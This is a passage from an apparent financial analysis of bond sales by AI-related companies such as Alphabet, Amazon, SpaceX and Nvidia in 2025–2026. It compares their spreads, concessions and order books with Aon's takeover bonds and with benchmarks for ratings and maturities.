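Queen's comparison with BB bonds would require much wider spreads. The average BB bond traded at a spread of 150 bp on 28 August, the lowest since at least November 2023, and stayed at or above that level in September. An AA or A bond would have needed a spread at least 35 bp above the AI group's average to match it. The averages therefore don't support the comparison as a general description of AI debt, but they don't rule out individual cases. PIMCO found that the share of the US market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 bp relative to the index within two months had recently reached its highest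 level since April 2025, so there were many outliers. Queen may also have been thinking of special-purpose companies that own single data centres, whose bonds can trade at wider spreads than those of the technology company behind the project.

Bonds could also reach the BB average more easily in late August, when it was only 150 bp. By mid-November, the average was 112 bp for BBB bonds and 196 bp for BB, so a bond with a spread of 150 bp would have been slightly closer to the BBB average.

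## Which AI issuers paid a premium, and how much did each pay?

Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, eight days apart. Nvidia paid about 65 bp above Treasuries on its 30-year bonds and SpaceX paid 175 bp, so Goldman's average of 115 bp for AI issuers is a poor guide to what any one of them paid. Ratings explain only part of the roughly 110 bp gap between the two companies. Nvidia is rated AA and SpaceX BBB, but average spreads for those ratings were only about 45 bp apart in September.

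The table covers large dollar bond sales from September 2025 to August 2026 and shows ratings by broad letter grade. Each row gives the longest bond with a known spread, because the premiums were generally largest on long bonds. Rows with different maturities are not quite comparable. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, for example, each paid 12 to 15 bp more to borrow for 40 years than for 30.

| Sale | Size ($ billion) | Rating | Bond | Initial talk | Final spread | Concession | Peak orders ($ billion) |
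|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 24 September 2025 | 18 | BBB | 40-year | missing | 137 bp | missing | almost 88 |
| Meta, 30 October 2025 | 30 | AA | 40-year | missing | 110 bp | missing | 125 |
| Amazon, 17 November 2025 | 15 | AA | missing | missing | missing | missing | about 80 |
| Oracle, early February 2026 | 25 | BBB | missing | missing | missing | missing | over 115 |
| Alphabet, 9 February 2026 | 20 | AA | 40-year | missing | 95 bp | missing | over 100 |
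| Amazon, 10 March 2026 | 37 | AA | 50-year | missing | about 130 bp | missing | about 126 |
| Meta, 30 April 2026 | 25 | AA | missing | missing | missing | missing | 96 |
| Nvidia, 15 June 2026 | 25 | AA | 30-year | missing | about 65 bp | missing | 85 |
| SpaceX, 23 June 2026 | 25 | BBB | 30-year | about 200 bp | 175 bp | none (first bonds) | almost 90 |
| Amazon, 7 July 2026 | 25 | AA | 40-year | 145 bp | 125 bp | 18–21 bp | 62 |
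| Meta's Texas project, late July 2026 | 12.5 | investment grade | missing | same as final spread | missing | missing | missing |
| Alphabet, 6 August 2026 | 25 | AA | 40-year | 155 bp | 130 bp | up to 15 bp (inferred) | 115 |

### Alphabet in February and August

Alphabet is the best case for measuring the change because it sold dollar bonds of the same seven maturities twice in six months. On 9 February it raised $20 billion. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a financial news service's running list of new bond sales, gives the spreads on the seven tranches, from 27 bp on the three-year bond to 95 bp on the 40-year bond. Investors placed more than $100 billion of orders, according to Particle News.

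Thermo Fisher, a lower-rated maker of laboratory equipment, sold bonds on the same day, which allows a rough comparison. Alphabet paid 4 bp less than Thermo Fisher on five-year bonds, 9 bp less on seven-year bonds and 7 bp less on ten-year bonds. Both companies paid 75 bp on 20-year bonds, so Alphabet's better rating saved it nothing at that maturity, even in February, when demand for its bonds was very strong.

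Alphabet returned to the bond market on 6 August to borrow $25 billion. The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026) reports that the 40-year tranche opened at 155 bp and ended at 130 bp, 35 bp wider than in February. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount on offer, but the banks had started from a generous price.

In a preview of the sale republished by Advisor Perspectives, Bloomberg's reporters put the opening concession at up to 40 bp, depending on the tranche. If the full 40 bp applied to the 40-year bond, then Alphabet's existing 40-year bonds were trading at:

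155 bp − 40 bp = 115 bp

and the final concession was:

130 bp − 115 bp = 15 bp

This is an inference, and 15 bp is the upper limit. If the 40 bp applied to another tranche, the old 40-year bonds were trading wider than 115 bp, and the concession on the new ones was smaller.

On these figures, at least 20 bp of the 35 bp rise since February had already happened in the trading of Alphabet's old bonds, so the concession alone leaves out more than half of the increase in what Alphabet paid.

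Alphabet's 40-year coupon rose from 5.75% to 6.50% between the two sales. About 35 bp of that 75 bp increase came from the wider spread and the other 40 bp from higher Treasury yields, which raised borrowing costs for every company. On the $2.5 billion tranche, the wider spread costs Alphabet about $8.75 million a year and the higher Treasury yields about $10 million.

The coupons also allow rough estimates of some of the other August spreads. The coupons come from two notices by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and the August notice, *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

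The 30-year estimate is the most reliable. The US government sells no bond longer than 30 years, so investors measure 30-year and 40-year corporate bonds against the same Treasury, and the difference between the two coupons should be close to the difference between the two spreads. In August the 30-year coupon was 12.5 bp lower than the 40-year coupon, which puts the 30-year spread at about 117 bp. The same method gives 85 bp for February, when the actual spread was 83 bp. Companies usually round their coupons, so an error of a few basis points is normal, and 115 to 120 bp is a fair range for August.

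Longport's *Ignoring AI CapEx Concerns! Alphabet Plans $25 Billion Bond Issuance* puts the ten-year Treasury yield at about 4.65% on the day. Alphabet's ten-year bond had a 5.45% coupon, so its spread was roughly 80 bp. The 20-year estimate is rougher because it assumes that the 20-year Treasury yield rose by 40 to 48 bp, the range implied by the ten-year and 30-year figures.

| Maturity | February spread | August spread | February coupon | August coupon |
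|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | not sold | missing (initial talk 60 bp) | – | 4.500% |
| 3 years | 27 bp | missing (initial talk 70 bp) | 3.700% | 4.625% |
| 5 years | 43 bp | missing | 4.100% | 4.875% |
| 7 years | 53 bp | missing | 4.400% | 5.200% |
| 10 years | 63 bp | about 80 bp (inferred) | 4.800% | 5.450% |
| 20 years | 75 bp | about 100–110 bp (inferred) | 5.500% | 6.250% |
| 30 years | 83 bp | about 115–120 bp (inferred) | 5.650% | 6.375% |
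| 40 years | 95 bp | 130 bp | 5.750% | 6.500% |

The 6 August edition of MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026) lists the initial price talk for the two shortest bonds. If the banks cut the three-year spread by 25 bp, as they did on the 40-year bond, it ended near 45 bp, compared with 27 bp in February.

Alphabet's spread rose about twice as much on its 30-year and 40-year bonds as on its ten-year bonds. On the four longest tranches, which raised $14.5 billion, the wider spreads cost Alphabet roughly $40 million a year. That is a very small amount for a company planning to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

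Little of the rise came from the wider market, where the average BBB spread was only 7 or 8 bp higher in early September than at its low in May. Alphabet's sale had priced more than six weeks before Reuters cited it in September.

### Amazon's weak July sale

A month before Alphabet's return, Amazon surprised investors with a $25 billion bond sale. Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) lists spreads of 40 bp for three years, 55 bp for five, 70 bp for seven, 80 bp for ten, 100 bp for 20, 110 bp for 30 and 125 bp for 40. It gives Amazon's ratings as A1, AA and AA-. A1 is Moody's equivalent of A+, so the agencies disagreed about whether Amazon belonged in the AA band.

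Amazon's spreads were wider than Alphabet's February spreads by 12 or 13 bp at three and five years, 17 bp at seven and ten years, and 25 to 30 bp at longer maturities. The companies differ, but the change in Alphabet's own spreads followed the same pattern. In both cases, investors wanted more extra yield the longer they had to lend.

TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the banks cut the spread on Amazon's 40-year bond by 20 bp, so they must have opened at about 145 bp. *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts put the concession on Amazon's longest bonds at 18 to 21 bp. If the analysts measured it at the final price, Amazon's banks first offered a concession of about 40 bp, the same as the largest that Alphabet's banks discussed in August.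 In early August, Goldman's Zach Ablon mentioned a concession of as much as 20 bp on one very large deal, probably Amazon's.

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that orders for Amazon's bonds peaked near $62 billion and fell to about $41 billion after the banks cut the spread. Final orders were therefore about 1.6 times the size of the sale. J.P. Morgan Asset Management gives a figure of 1.4 times for the first surprise deal of the second half, which is probably the same sale.

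Investors withdrew about 34% of their orders for Amazon's bonds, roughly twice what a 20 bp tightening would normally remove. In the 2019–2023 sample that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied, orders fell by about 0.8% for each basis point of tightening, which implies a drop of about 16%. The comparison is a little rough because the 20 bp applies to the 40-year tranche and the orders to the whole deal, but many of Amazon's buyers evidently wanted the bonds only at close to the opening price.

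Amazon had also lost orders during an earlier bond sale. Its $15 billion sale in November 2025 attracted about $80 billion of initial orders and then lost about half of them, according to 9fin, a credit news service. The remaining orders were still around 2.7 times the size of the sale, a much higher ratio than in July.

Amazon's March sale, held during a war in the Middle East, went better. It raised $37 billion in dollars as part of what IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) ranks as the biggest corporate bond sale on record. AllMind AI's *Amazon Looks to Borrow Almost $50 Billion Through Bond Sales* gives orders of about $126 billion, 3.4 times the dollar amount, and a spread of about 130 bp on the longest bond, which runs for 50 years. A 40-year bond would normally have paid somewhat less, so Amazon's long-term spread had probably widened by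 July, but the difference may have been only a few basis points.

Torsten Slok of Apollo calculated that coverage of hyperscaler deals fell from nearly 5 times in February to below 2 times in July, while coverage in the whole investment-grade market fell by only about half a point (Fortune, 2026). The July figure must count final orders, because Amazon's peak coverage was 2.5 times. Many other published figures count peak orders, which can make a deal look much more popular than it was.

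Alphabet paid about the same as Amazon on ten-year bonds, 5 to 10 bp more on 30-year bonds and 5 bp more on 40-year bonds, even though it has a higher credit rating and attracted far more orders in August than Amazon had in July. Market conditions differed between the two sales, but by the summer a higher rating within the AA band seems to have saved a company very little when it sold $25 billion of bonds at once.

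### Meta's own bonds and its Texas project

*An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, paying spreads of 98 bp on its 30-year bonds and 110 bp on its 40-year bonds. Alphabet paid 15 bp less at each maturity a little over three months later.

Investors placed $125 billion of orders for Meta's October bonds, more than four times the amount on offer. The bonds evidently still performed badly by Bank of America's measure. The bank's analysts, in the note that Gerut quotes, called Amazon's July deal the worst performance by a hyperscaler's new bonds since Meta's sale.

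Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds on 30 April 2026. Peak orders were $96 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that nearly all six tranches had wider spreads than in October. At least one highly rated hyperscaler was therefore paying wider spreads well before the summer, though the size of the increase is unknown because the exact spreads are missing.

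A firm linked to BlackRock, not Meta itself, sold $12.5 billion of bonds for Meta's Texas data centre in late July. The Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives describes early demand as lackluster. The bonds ended the day at their initial price talk, which rarely happens in the investment-grade market.

The average cut from initial price talk in the 2019–2023 sample was 25 bp. If the banks on the Texas deal had allowed for a similar cut, its borrowers paid about 25 bp more than the banks had hoped. That estimate is speculative, and because the deal's spread is missing, its cost can't be compared with that of Meta's own bonds.

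### Oracle and SpaceX, the two BBB borrowers

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on 24 September 2025. It paid a spread of 137 bp on a 40-year tranche and attracted almost $88 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Five weeks later, Meta paid 27 bp less for the same maturity. That gap is small given the difference in their ratings, which suggests that investors were not yet very worried about Oracle.

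Oracle's next big sale was in early February 2026. MNI gives the size as $25 billion in eight tranches, while Eufinger and Sakasai give $30 billion. The lower figure is more likely, because *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026) also gives $25 billion. The spreads are missing. Oracle's order book must have exceeded $115 billion, because The Next Web ranks Alphabet's August orders of that size behind Oracle's. Oracle has the weakest rating of the hyperscalers, but its deal was one of the year's most popular, presumably because the yield was high enough.

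SpaceX had never sold bonds before June 2026, so it had no new-issue concession, and its premium has to be measured against other borrowers' bonds. Its ten-year bond paid a spread of 140 bp, about 40 bp more than the average for BBB debt, according to a Bloomberg story in Treasury & Risk (2026). Quartz (2026) compares it with the ten-year bonds of Intel, a chip maker with a similar rating, and finds a gap of about 50 bp.

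The comparison with Intel is better because it matches both rating and maturity, although a single company's spreads can be unusually wide or tight for reasons specific to that company. An extra 50 bp on the $6 billion ten-year tranche costs SpaceX $30 million a year.

The banks first marketed SpaceX's bonds at even wider spreads. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026) reports that the ten-year spread narrowed by about 25 bp during the day. The 30-year spread narrowed by a similar amount to 175 bp, according to CCStartup's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026). Coupons ranged from 5.35% on the five-year bonds to 6.65% on the 30-year bonds, according to SpaceX (2026). Demand was strongest for the five-year bonds. Treasury & Risk attributes both that preference and the wide spread to concern about the company's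 cash flow.

Orders for SpaceX's bonds fell about 19%, from almost $90 billion to $73 billion, as the banks cut the spread. The average drop in the 2019–2023 sample was also 19%. Final orders were 2.9 times the size of the deal, compared with 1.6 times for Amazon two weeks later. Investors had more doubts about SpaceX as a borrower, but it offered 65 bp more than Amazon on 30-year bonds, and most of the buyers stayed.

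### Nvidia paid little, and Microsoft stayed away

Nvidia's bond sale on 15 June shows that an AI company could still borrow on ordinary terms. Mealha reports that Nvidia planned to raise about $20 billion and increased this to $25 billion after orders reached $85 billion. Its longest bonds, due in 2056, paid about 65 bp, according to the Miami Herald. Three weeks later, Amazon paid 45 bp more for the same maturity.

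Part of this was luck, because news of a framework deal between the US and Iran had just pushed investment-grade spreads to their lowest since early February. Nvidia also had not sold bonds since 2021, when it raised only $5 billion, so investors owned little of its debt. Nvidia sells the chips that the hyperscalers are borrowing to buy, which makes it an AI issuer under most definitions but puts it in a rather different financial position.

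Microsoft seems to have sold no bonds in this period. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) attributes roughly $194 billion of bonds in 2026 to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and does not mention Microsoft. SiliconANGLE lists Microsoft among the companies that have relied on debt and equity markets to pay for AI, but does not identify a sale by the company. Eufinger and Sakasai expect Microsoft to be the only one of the five hyperscalers with much cash left after its investments, so it had less need to borrow.

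Microsoft sold no new bonds, so it paid no premium. Any premium investors wanted would have shown up only in the trading of its existing bonds, and in early August their spreads were at or below the AA average. That comparison is fairly lenient, because Microsoft had for years been one of the very few companies with an AAA rating.

### Who paid the most for their rating?

Ranking the premiums fairly requires bonds of the same maturity and a benchmark for each rating. Thirty-year bonds are the best choice because a 30-year spread is available or easy to estimate for six of the companies.

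In September, spreads averaged about 55 bp for AA bonds, 66 bp for A and 99 bp for BBB. Spreads on bonds with more than seven years left were about 1.2 times the market average, so multiplying each rating's average by 1.2 gives long-bond benchmarks of 66 bp, 79 bp and 119 bp. Thermo Fisher's 20-year spread of 75 bp in February is close to the 79 bp benchmark for A-rated bonds, which gives the method some support.

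| Sale | 30-year spread | Benchmark for the rating | Premium over benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | 175 bp | 119 bp | 56 bp |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | about 117 bp (inferred) | 66 bp | about 51 bp |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 110 bp | 66–79 bp | 31–44 bp |
| Meta, October 2025 | 98 bp | 66 bp | 32 bp |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | 83 bp | 66 bp | 17 bp |
| Oracle, September 2025 | about 124 bp (from its 40-year bond) | 119 bp | about 5 bp |
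| Nvidia, June 2026 | about 65 bp | 66 bp | none |

SpaceX paid the largest premium, but the benchmarks are too rough for its small lead over Alphabet to mean much. Relative to the benchmark, Alphabet paid more. Its August spread was about 1.8 times the usual level for its rating, compared with about 1.5 times for SpaceX. Amazon's premium is a range because its rating is split, and treating it as an A borrower lowers the premium to 31 bp.

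The two 2025 rows are less reliable because the benchmarks date from a year later. Oracle's position is especially out of date because the cost of insuring its debt reached a record in October 2026. If it had sold 30-year bonds that autumn, it would almost certainly have paid far more than 5 bp over the benchmark. The ranking also omits Meta's April bonds, which would probably have ranked above its October ones.

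The September averages imply that AI issuers as a group paid about 38 bp more than other issuers of bonds with similar ratings and maturities. Amazon paid close to that premium in July. Alphabet and SpaceX paid well above it on their long bonds, but their premiums were smaller at shorter maturities. Alphabet's ten-year bond had a spread of about 80 bp, only about 14 bp above the AA benchmark.

### What happened after the sales

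When spreads widen after a sale, the bonds' buyers bear the loss, not the company. Within three days of SpaceX's sale, a large dealer was quoting the 30-year bonds up to 28 bp wider than their issue spread, according to Lane (2026) in *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*. Buyers' losses across all five tranches reached about $305 million relative to Treasuries, or 1.2% of the money raised. Connect CRE puts the ten-year spread above 160 bp, compared with 140 bp at issue.

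Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, had expected some widening but "not this much". Trzcinka attributed the widening to a fall of more than $600 billion in SpaceX's market value, the extra bonds the company sold when it enlarged the deal, and uncertainty about how to price such an unusual borrower.

SpaceX therefore paid the largest premium in the table but, judging by those quotes, still got a bargain. Selling its 30-year bonds at a spread of 203 bp would have cost it another $9.8 million a year (28 bp on $3.5 billion).

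Spreads on Nvidia's long bonds also widened, but by only about 8 bp, which left the 30-year spread at around 73 bp. That was still narrower than the spread on Alphabet's 30-year bonds when they were issued in February.

One company's sale could also widen the spreads on another's bonds. Gerut reports that hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 bp on the day of Amazon's July deal. That raised the starting point for pricing the other hyperscalers' next bonds.

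Spreads on Alphabet's longer February bonds had tightened by late June, so their buyers were doing well. Judging by the August concession, the 40-year bonds were probably trading at 115 bp or wider by 6 August, after the July sell-off in AI bonds. A spread 20 bp wider than at issue lowers the price of a bond that long by about 3%, or roughly $50 million on the $1.75 billion tranche.

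## How did banks, insurers and industrial companies fare?

On 14 September 2026 the insurance broker Aon paid 115 bp above Treasuries to borrow for 30 years. Alphabet, which has a far better credit rating, had paid about 117 bp for the same maturity less than six weeks earlier. Aon's sale is the best evidence that investors were giving borrowers outside AI better terms relative to their credit ratings. The evidence for banks and industrial companies is mostly indirect.

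### Aon's takeover bonds

Aon is a broker that arranges insurance for businesses and advises them on risk. It earns commissions and fees, and the insurers pay the claims. At the end of August it agreed to buy USI, a smaller US broker, from the investment firm KKR and other shareholders for $17 billion.

Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds in seven tranches, with maturities from three to 30 years, to fund its takeover of USI (Smith and Gambale, 2026, *Aon Raises $13.5 Billion From Bond Sale to Fund USI Takeover*). Orders peaked at $65 billion, 4.8 times the amount on offer. The banks cut the spread on the 30-year tranche from an initial 150 bp to 115 bp during the day. The spreads on the six shorter tranches are missing.

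The amount of debt was one of several disadvantages for the sale. Aon borrowed about the full cost of the takeover. It drew another $4 billion of loans when the purchase closed on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Aon Completes $17 Billion USI Deal to Expand U.S. Middle-Market Reach* (2026), which brought the total to $17.5 billion.

In return, Aon got a fairly modest amount of profit. Carrier Management (2026) puts the net price, after some tax benefits, at $16.7 billion, or about 14.5 times USI's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Those earnings include gains that Aon expects from the merger but has not yet made:

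$16.7 billion / 14.5 ≈ $1.15 billion a year

Aon expects the merger gains to reach about $395 million a year. If the $1.15 billion earnings figure includes all of them, USI was earning about $760 million a year on its own, and Aon paid 22 times that. Rosanes reported in *Aon's debt nearly doubles as USI close approaches* (2026) that Aon's total debt had nearly doubled by its third-quarter results.

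On the day of the sale, the rating agency Fitch placed Aon's debt on "Rating Watch Negative", a warning that it might soon downgrade the company. Fitch expected the takeover to raise Aon's credit risk for at least two years, with debt at roughly four times a measure of earnings through the end of 2027.

S&P rated Aon A-, the lowest rating in the A range, while Moody's rated it Baa2, which is equivalent to BBB and two steps lower. Carrier Management reports that Aon expected to keep both ratings.

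Borrowing costs rose that day after the leaders of the biggest AI companies called for slower development of the technology. A jump in oil prices also added to worries about inflation, two days before a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates. The AI news may have helped Aon slightly, since investors with a new reason to worry about AI might have preferred to lend to an insurance broker.

Aon had some advantages as a borrower. It was paying for a single purchase at a known price, and it did not expect to buy back shares in the near term because it wanted to repay debt first. Its lenders could therefore hope that it would owe less in a few years. Alphabet's lenders could expect its debt to grow a lot, because the company had told investors through its banks that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year, The Next Web reported.

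The 30-year tranche attracted the most demand, possibly in part because of its terms. If the takeover had collapsed, Aon would have had to buy back the other six tranches at 101 cents on the dollar, but not the 30-year bonds. Without the takeover debt, Aon would have been a much safer borrower, so spreads on its remaining bonds would probably have narrowed. A 30-year bond of this kind has a duration of about 13, so its price rises by 1% if its spread falls by about 8 bp. Any bigger fall would have left the 30-year bondholders better off than a repayment at 101 would have.

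Even allowing for that, the demand for Aon's bonds is striking because it was strongest for the 30-year bonds. Investors asked the hyperscalers for the largest premiums on long bonds, and SpaceX's buyers preferred its five-year tranche.

### Aon compared with the AI issuers

Relative to the size of their sales, Aon and Alphabet drew almost the same demand. Alphabet's peak orders were 4.6 times the $25 billion it sold, compared with 4.8 times for Aon. The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) puts Alphabet's sale at $24.15 billion, which would raise its coverage to 4.8 times as well.

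Aon and Alphabet probably also had similar final order coverage. If orders fell by the usual 0.8% or so per basis point of tightening, final coverage was about 3.5 times for Aon and 3.7 times for Alphabet.

Comparing 30-year spreads is more useful. This table's benchmarks are the approximate spreads on ordinary long bonds in September: 66 bp for AA borrowers, 79 bp for A and 119 bp for BBB.

| Borrower | Sale in 2026 | Rating | 30-year spread | Premium over benchmark | Peak coverage of whole sale |
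|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 15 June | AA | about 65 bp | none | 3.4 times |
| Amazon | 7 July | AA or A | 110 bp | 31–44 bp | 2.5 times |
| Aon | 14 September | A or BBB | 115 bp | −4 to 36 bp | 4.8 times |
| Alphabet | 6 August | AA | about 117 bp (inferred) | about 51 bp | 4.6 times |
| SpaceX | 23 June | BBB | 175 bp | 56 bp | 3.6 times |

The 2 bp difference between Aon's and Alphabet's spreads is smaller than the likely error in the Alphabet estimate, so the two companies paid practically the same. Comparing Aon's 115 bp for 30 years with Alphabet's 130 bp for 40 years would overstate the difference, because most of that 15 bp compensates investors for the extra ten years.

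Alphabet did not pay much less than Aon, despite its much higher credit rating. Portfolio Adviser's *AI debt issuance is ‘transforming’ the corporate bond market* reports that S&P rated Alphabet AA+ in late 2025. That is five steps above Aon's A-. On the benchmarks for long bonds, an AA company should pay 13 bp less than an A company and 53 bp less than a BBB company. The DESK puts Alphabet's 30-year tranche at $4.5 billion, so the missing discount costs it between $6 million and $24 million a year.

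The difference in sale dates explains little, because the market's average spread barely changed from mid-August to mid-October and Aon sold its bonds on the worse day.

Aon's premium is uncertain because its rating is split. It paid 36 bp more than normal for an A borrower, but slightly less than normal for a BBB one. The lower end of that range is more plausible because its two ratings average BBB+ and Fitch was already considering a downgrade. Aon therefore paid roughly what is normal for a company of its credit quality, a less impressive result than the size of its order book suggests. The AI borrowers, apart from Nvidia, paid well above what is normal for their credit quality.

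SpaceX, the AI issuer closest to Aon in rating, paid 60 bp more than Aon on 30-year bonds, or $6 million a year in extra interest on every $1 billion borrowed. Some of the difference arose because SpaceX was new to the bond market and investors worried about its cash flow.

Aon's new-issue concession is unknown but can be estimated. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said in the KSL story that recent insurance deals needed little or no concession. If that applies to Aon, and "little" means at most 5 bp, Aon's existing 30-year bonds would have been trading at a spread of 110 to 115 bp, and the banks' opening spread of 150 bp would have included a concession of 35 to 40 bp.

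Alphabet's banks also started with a concession of up to 40 bp, which the Bloomberg preview on Advisor Perspectives (2026) described as more generous than usual. "These deals need higher concessions due to investor appetite softening," said Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management. If the estimate is right, competition among investors removed nearly all of Aon's concession. Alphabet still paid up to 15 bp and Amazon 18 to 21 bp.

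The takeover debt may have raised Aon's borrowing costs even if the concession was small. Investors had known about the purchase for two weeks, so the spread on Aon's old bonds may already have widened.

### Drug makers, banks and industrial companies

Moran also mentioned acquisition financings by drug companies but didn't name them. Aon's $13.5 billion sale was the year's second-largest investment-grade deal tied to a merger or acquisition, after the $20 billion that Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company, raised in February. The drug companies' deals must therefore have been smaller than Aon's, unless Moran was including Abbott's.

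Part of the split may have been between very large sales and ordinary ones, because large sales need more buyers and extra buyers cost more to attract. Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in a single day, almost twice as much as Aon, and no acquisition financing outside AI came close to that size in August or September. Nvidia paid no premium, which is the main evidence against this explanation, but it sold on an unusually good day and after five years away from the market.

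Abbott might have been a better comparison than Aon, but it sold its bonds in February, when Alphabet could still borrow for 30 years at a spread of 83 bp. A very large sale by a traditional issuer in late summer would have been the best test of whether investors disliked AI debt in particular, but no such sale seems to have taken place.

The best evidence on banks is the price of insuring their debt. In mid-September, Torsten Slok of Apollo observed that the cost of credit default swaps had risen for hyperscalers but stayed steady for banks, the largest group of borrowers by industry, Chief Investment Officer reported. This suggests that investors had not become more worried about banks, but it does not show how easily a bank could sell a new bond.

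There is even less evidence on industrial companies. Index averages are little help because bond indices class technology companies as industrials, so a published spread for "industrials" normally includes Alphabet and Meta.

A rough estimate is possible by removing both AI issuers and banks from the market average:

rest = (market − AI share × AI spread − bank share × bank spread) / remaining share

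In 2025, JPMorgan's analysts found that companies tied to AI made up 14% of the investment-grade market, slightly more than banks did. With 14% for each group, spreads of 78 bp for the market and 115 bp for AI, and an assumed 60 bp for banks, the calculation is:

(78 − 0.14 × 115 − 0.14 × 60) / 0.72 ≈ 74 bp

Assuming a bank spread of 80 bp lowers the result to 70 bp. Using Papai's narrower AI group, which makes up 6% of the market, gives 75 to 78 bp. These estimates are all at or below the market average, except the top of the range, which is above it by a fraction of a basis point.

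The remaining borrowers include insurers, utilities and property companies as well as industrial companies. But industrial companies make up a large part of the group, so as a whole they could hardly have been in serious trouble when its average was so low, though some individual companies could have been. The estimate covers bonds that were already trading, so it cannot confirm the "spirited bidding" for new industrial bonds that Reuters described.

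### How traditional were the traditional issuers?

Matt Brill of Invesco pointed out in Chief Investment Officer that AI spending supported banks, utilities and industrial companies. Investors therefore could not avoid exposure to AI just by staying out of AI companies' bonds.

Banks earn fees from selling AI bonds and interest from lending to data-centre projects. Utilities supply the electricity, and some industrial companies make the generators and cooling equipment. Goldman Sachs found in 2025 that bonds from AI-related sectors beat other non-financial bonds once it excluded the direct AI issuers. Part of the demand for traditional bonds may therefore have come from the AI boom, because these companies gained from the spending without borrowing as much.

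Utilities are especially hard to label. Chief Investment Officer gives estimates of $300 billion to $570 billion for AI-related borrowing in 2026, counting chip makers, utilities and other businesses connected to the build-out. JPMorgan's list of 75 AI companies also included Duke Energy. An investor who sells Alphabet's bonds to buy a utility's might see this as moving out of AI, but an analyst adding up AI debt would count the utility's bonds too.

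In some cases the supplier could be more exposed to an AI slump than the hyperscaler. If demand for AI disappointed, Alphabet could cut its investment and still have its advertising income. A utility that had borrowed to build a power station for a data centre would be left with the power station and the debt, unless its contract protected it. The utility might still have the steadier business overall, but its bonds would protect investors less from a slump than the word "traditional" implies.

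Aon's connection to AI is weaker. EconoTimes reports that Aon's chief executive, Greg Case, warned in October that clusters of data centres could limit access to debt, and that the company was concerned about one disruption affecting several sites and insurance policies. Aon evidently follows this market closely, but as a broker it does not pay the claims, and the takeover was mainly an investment in insurance for midsized US businesses. This makes Aon a good example of a borrower outside AI but a poor guide to banks and utilities.

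John Queen of Capital Group attributed the low spreads outside the hyperscalers to a strong economy. The same Chief Investment Officer article describes the AI build-out as one of the most important drivers of the US economy in 2026. If both are right, AI spending was helping to keep spreads low even for companies not involved in it, and those spreads could widen if the spending stopped.

Steady CDS prices for banks suggest that investors were not very worried about this risk in September. The prices don't show whether investors had judged the risk correctly or had not thought much about it.

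### Did AI borrowing make other companies' debt more expensive?

Late in 2025, Stephen Snowden, head of fixed income at the fund manager Artemis, told Portfolio Adviser that heavy AI borrowing could raise costs for all other borrowers, "like ripples in a pond". If an AA-rated technology company's bonds start to offer the same spread as an A-rated manufacturer's, an investor can switch to the safer company without giving up any yield. If enough investors sell the manufacturer's bonds to do this, its spread widens and it has to pay more the next time it borrows.

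Snowden was unsure whether this would happen. Investors might instead treat the technology companies as A-rated borrowers, without changing other borrowers' spreads. Snowden expected the highest-rated bonds to do worse than the rest, without a wider upheaval.

That forecast looks accurate so far. The average A-rated bond paid 17 bp more than the average AA bond in the spring, but only 9 bp more by 16 November. The gap narrowed because spreads rose more for AA issuers, which include most of the hyperscalers, than for A issuers. The average A spread rose by only 8 bp. Even if AI borrowing caused that entire increase, an A-rated company selling $5 billion of bonds would pay only $4 million more a year in interest.

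Index funds could spread the effect in another way. Christian Hantel of the fund manager Vontobel told Portfolio Adviser that AI-related bonds could grow to 15–20% of most corporate bond indices, in some cases overtaking US banks. A fund that tracks an index has to hold bonds in roughly the same proportions as the index. If the AI share rose from 14% to 20%, a $10 billion fund with no new money would have to sell about $600 million of other companies' bonds. A fund receiving enough new money could spend more of it on AI bonds and sell nothing.

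AI borrowing can also lower other companies' borrowing costs. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company. Once a fund has all the Alphabet and Meta bonds it is allowed to own, it has to put its remaining cash elsewhere, and the extra demand lowers other borrowers' spreads. Moran described something close to this in the story on KSL, saying that investors still had cash to lend but many increasingly preferred to put it outside AI.

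In late summer, the second effect seems to have been at least as strong as the first. Three weeks after Alphabet's sale, spreads on BB bonds, which are just below investment grade, fell to their lowest since at least November 2023. In early September, BBB spreads were slightly above their May low but about 50 bp below their April 2025 peak. These figures show little sign that AI companies were crowding out weaker borrowers.

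Borrowing became more expensive for almost everyone later in the autumn. Between early September and mid-November, the average BBB spread rose by about 12 bp, and BB spreads rose by 46 bp from their August low. Competition from AI bonds is unlikely to be the main reason. It should have affected A and AA borrowers most, because their bonds are the closest substitutes for Alphabet's. Instead, spreads rose most for riskier borrowers, as they usually do when investors become more worried about the economy.

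## How did heavy borrowing and exposure limits push AI spreads up?

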